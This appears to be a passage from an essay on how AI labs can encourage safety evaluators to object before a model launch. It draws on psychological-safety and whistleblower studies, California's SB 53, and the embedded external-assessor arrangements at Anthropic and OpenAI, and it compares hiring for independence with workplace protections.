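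In the largest study, Sergio Castro, Florian Englmaier and Maria Guadalupe took the managers of more than 1,000 teams at a healthcare company and encouraged some, chosen at random, to hold regular one-to-one meetings about each employee's own needs. Those managers' teams gave higher ratings of psychological safety afterwards. Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) randomly assigned some leaders to seek criticism from their teams and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but seeking it had made no lasting difference.

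Both trials measured what employees said about their teams, but neither counted how many people raised an unwelcome finding. That count matters, since a team can feel safe because it never disagrees about anything important.

In a smaller 2014 experiment that did observe behaviour, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged a random half of them to speak up, discouraged the rest, and later gave an instruction that was plainly a mistake. Of the encouraged students, 82% challenged it, compared with 30% of the others.

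A few words from the person in charge had a far greater effect on these students than a workshop had on Raemer's anaesthetists. Students may be easier to influence than experienced doctors, and because the experiment had no neutral group, part of the gap must come from the discouragement. Still, a lab would probably gain more from training the executive who chairs the launch meeting than from sending evaluators on an assertiveness course.

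Psychological safety alone may not be enough to get people to speak up. Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found in 2021 that speaking up and holding back are not simply opposites. Psychological safety was more closely related to how much employees held back, while how much they spoke up depended more on whether they thought it would have any effect. An evaluator who trusts her manager completely may still say nothing if the last five objections changed no decision.

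### How a lab loses or changes a resistant recruit

If a lab hires someone independent, her colleagues may not like her. In 1951 Stanley Schachter placed confederates in discussion groups and had one of them disagree with the group throughout. Members first argued with him, then liked him less than the others and gave him the dullest jobs. A replication in 2014 found the same rejection, but weaker.

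Benoît Monin, Pamela Sawyer and Matthew Marquez found in 2008 that people who had gone along with an objectionable task disliked someone who had refused it on principle, while uninvolved observers admired the same person. Colleagues who approved a model may therefore resent an evaluator who didn't, even if people outside the company think well of her.

People whose values don't match their organisation's are also slightly more likely to leave. A 2005 meta-analysis by Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues found a correlation of −0.35 between how well employees' values matched their organisation's and their intention to quit, but only −0.14 between that match and actual departures.

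Employers sometimes force out employees who speak up. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies and found that, in 82% of cases where a named employee had exposed the fraud, the employee reported being fired, resigning under pressure or being given very different duties. These were serious frauds that became public, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen to an evaluator who questions a safety case.

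A moderate difference in departure rates could undo the effect of a lab's selection. Suppose the test raises the share of dissenters among new evaluators from 20% to 31%, but 30% of the dissenters leave each year, compared with 15% of the others. After three years, 34% of the dissenters and 61% of the others remain, so the share of dissenters is back to 20%.

Those departure rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI lab. The effects of friendship, shares and status on evaluators are plausible but also unmeasured. People say they would be less willing to report someone close to them, and a large shareholding probably has some influence. Status could work in either direction, because a senior evaluator has more to lose but also has a reputation that makes her harder to ignore or dismiss.

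Labs can deliberately make it harder for employees to object. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, stopping only after a public outcry. An evaluator under such an agreement would have had to weigh her money against her freedom to explain why she left.

### Lowering the price of an objection

There is good evidence that people object more when they have less to lose. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that American workers made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator after their state raised unemployment benefits. The higher benefits presumably didn't change the workers' personalities, but they made losing a job less frightening.

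The simplest step a lab can take is to collect evaluators' written judgements before anyone discusses the model. Deutsch and Gerard tested this in the 1950s with a version of Asch's experiment. Participants who wrote down their own answers before hearing the group's made far fewer errors, especially if they expected to hand in what they had written. But people also stick to mistaken first answers, so evaluators need an easy way to revise theirs when new evidence arrives.

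Another option is to give one named person the power to stop a release. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, 85% of students who thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Naming one person removes the excuse that someone else might act. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2024, when it said its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch. But everyone would also know whom to lobby, and other evaluators may be tempted to leave the worrying to that person.

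An evaluator would be harder to pressure if the lab couldn't easily dismiss her. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that elected trial judges in Pennsylvania imposed harsher sentences as their next election approached, which suggests that job insecurity can affect even professional judgement. A lab could offer a fixed term of several years, with pay that doesn't depend on launches or the share price. The lab would then struggle to remove an evaluator who turned out to be stubborn or incompetent, so secure tenure makes careful selection more important.

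Anonymous channels suit problems that many people could have noticed. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch reported in 2020 that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, though such companies may be better run in other ways. An anonymous channel may not hide an evaluator's identity. If only seven people have seen the 40 test records, the release manager will have a good idea who complained.

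California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most capable models after they raise concerns, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they have done about the report.

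This fits oversight roles better than most whistleblower laws do, but an evaluator who has seen three odd runs out of 40 may doubt that she has reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. Segarra lost her case against the New York Fed because her complaint fell outside the law she relied on. A lawsuit also takes years, and winning won't restore an employee's friendships at work or make another lab keen to hire her.

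### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both companies let outsiders do part of the judging. These *embedded assessors* work inside the lab but for another employer, so a delayed launch doesn't reduce the value of their shares or annoy the manager who writes their reviews.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools about as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), lists the exceptions, which include customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design of the models. Anthropic's other assessors have narrower access, and some need its approval to publish.

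Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research and Transluce are non-commercial or research-led groups that test how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in examining what happens inside models.

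| Assessor | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to Anthropic's own risk team | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Controls its own report, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |
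| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run, with METR choosing what to look for | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

The terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI leave the company a good deal of control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can complain to that committee but cannot stop a release.

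Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that the pilot falls well short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

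The rules on conversations matter most for an evaluator inside OpenAI, because they make Apollo a poor place to raise a doubt quietly. If she approaches Apollo without advance clearance from OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive discussion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal.

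Early results show that outsiders will disagree with a lab in public. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A good evaluator should be able to state this kind of measured, partial disagreement.

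Redaction weakens such statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything from the assessment that wasn't already public, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

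A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), asked the same day to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Until someone else sees the evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement and its willingness to say when a redaction matters.

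Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluation groups share funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, and exchange staff with each other and with the labs. This doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong. But people from one small network may share blind spots, in which case four assessors provide fewer than four independent opinions.

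Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they assess, yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture directly because no pooled or public fund exists. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Even an unpaid assessor needs the lab to invite it back, much as an audit firm wants to keep its client.

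### Selection and protection together

This rough calculation compares selection with a better workplace. As in the earlier example, 20% of qualified applicants would dissent when it matters, and the lab hires the top 10% on a test with a validity of 0.2. Suppose that written judgements, an ally and a more secure job together raise everyone's readiness to dissent by half a standard deviation. That is less than half the shift that Asch's ally or the surgeon's encouragement produced, because the effect may be smaller in a job than in an experiment. The last column uses the tense launches described earlier, in which each unselected evaluator has a 5% chance of dissenting.

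| | Chance that one evaluator dissents | Chance that at least one of five dissents in a tense launch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 23% |
| Selection only | 31% | 39% |
| Workplace measures only | 37% | 49% |
| Both | 50% | 69% |

On these assumptions, the workplace measures do somewhat more than selection. They also need no surplus of applicants and help everyone who already works at the lab. If they shifted people by only a quarter of a standard deviation, selection would do slightly more, so the ranking depends on the size of that shift, which nobody has measured. Doing both is clearly better than doing either alone.

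Hiring independent people and protecting those who object also affect each other. An independent recruit can be the ally several quieter colleagues need before they speak, so hiring her may bring more benefit than her own objections alone. Protection makes her less likely to leave. When objecting carries less risk, stubborn people will also object more, which gives the lab another reason to select for judgement rather than a taste for disagreement.

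Even with protections, someone still has to speak up first. SB 53 protects only people who decide to report, and METR's right to disclose redactions mattered because METR used it.

Executives can also withdraw many of these protections. They can shorten a fixed term, move an evaluator to another team or decline to renew an assessor's contract, and they will be most tempted to do so just before a launch they badly want. Laws and public bodies are harder to remove. Where a protection is only company policy, the outcome may depend on whether the people involved would still object without it.
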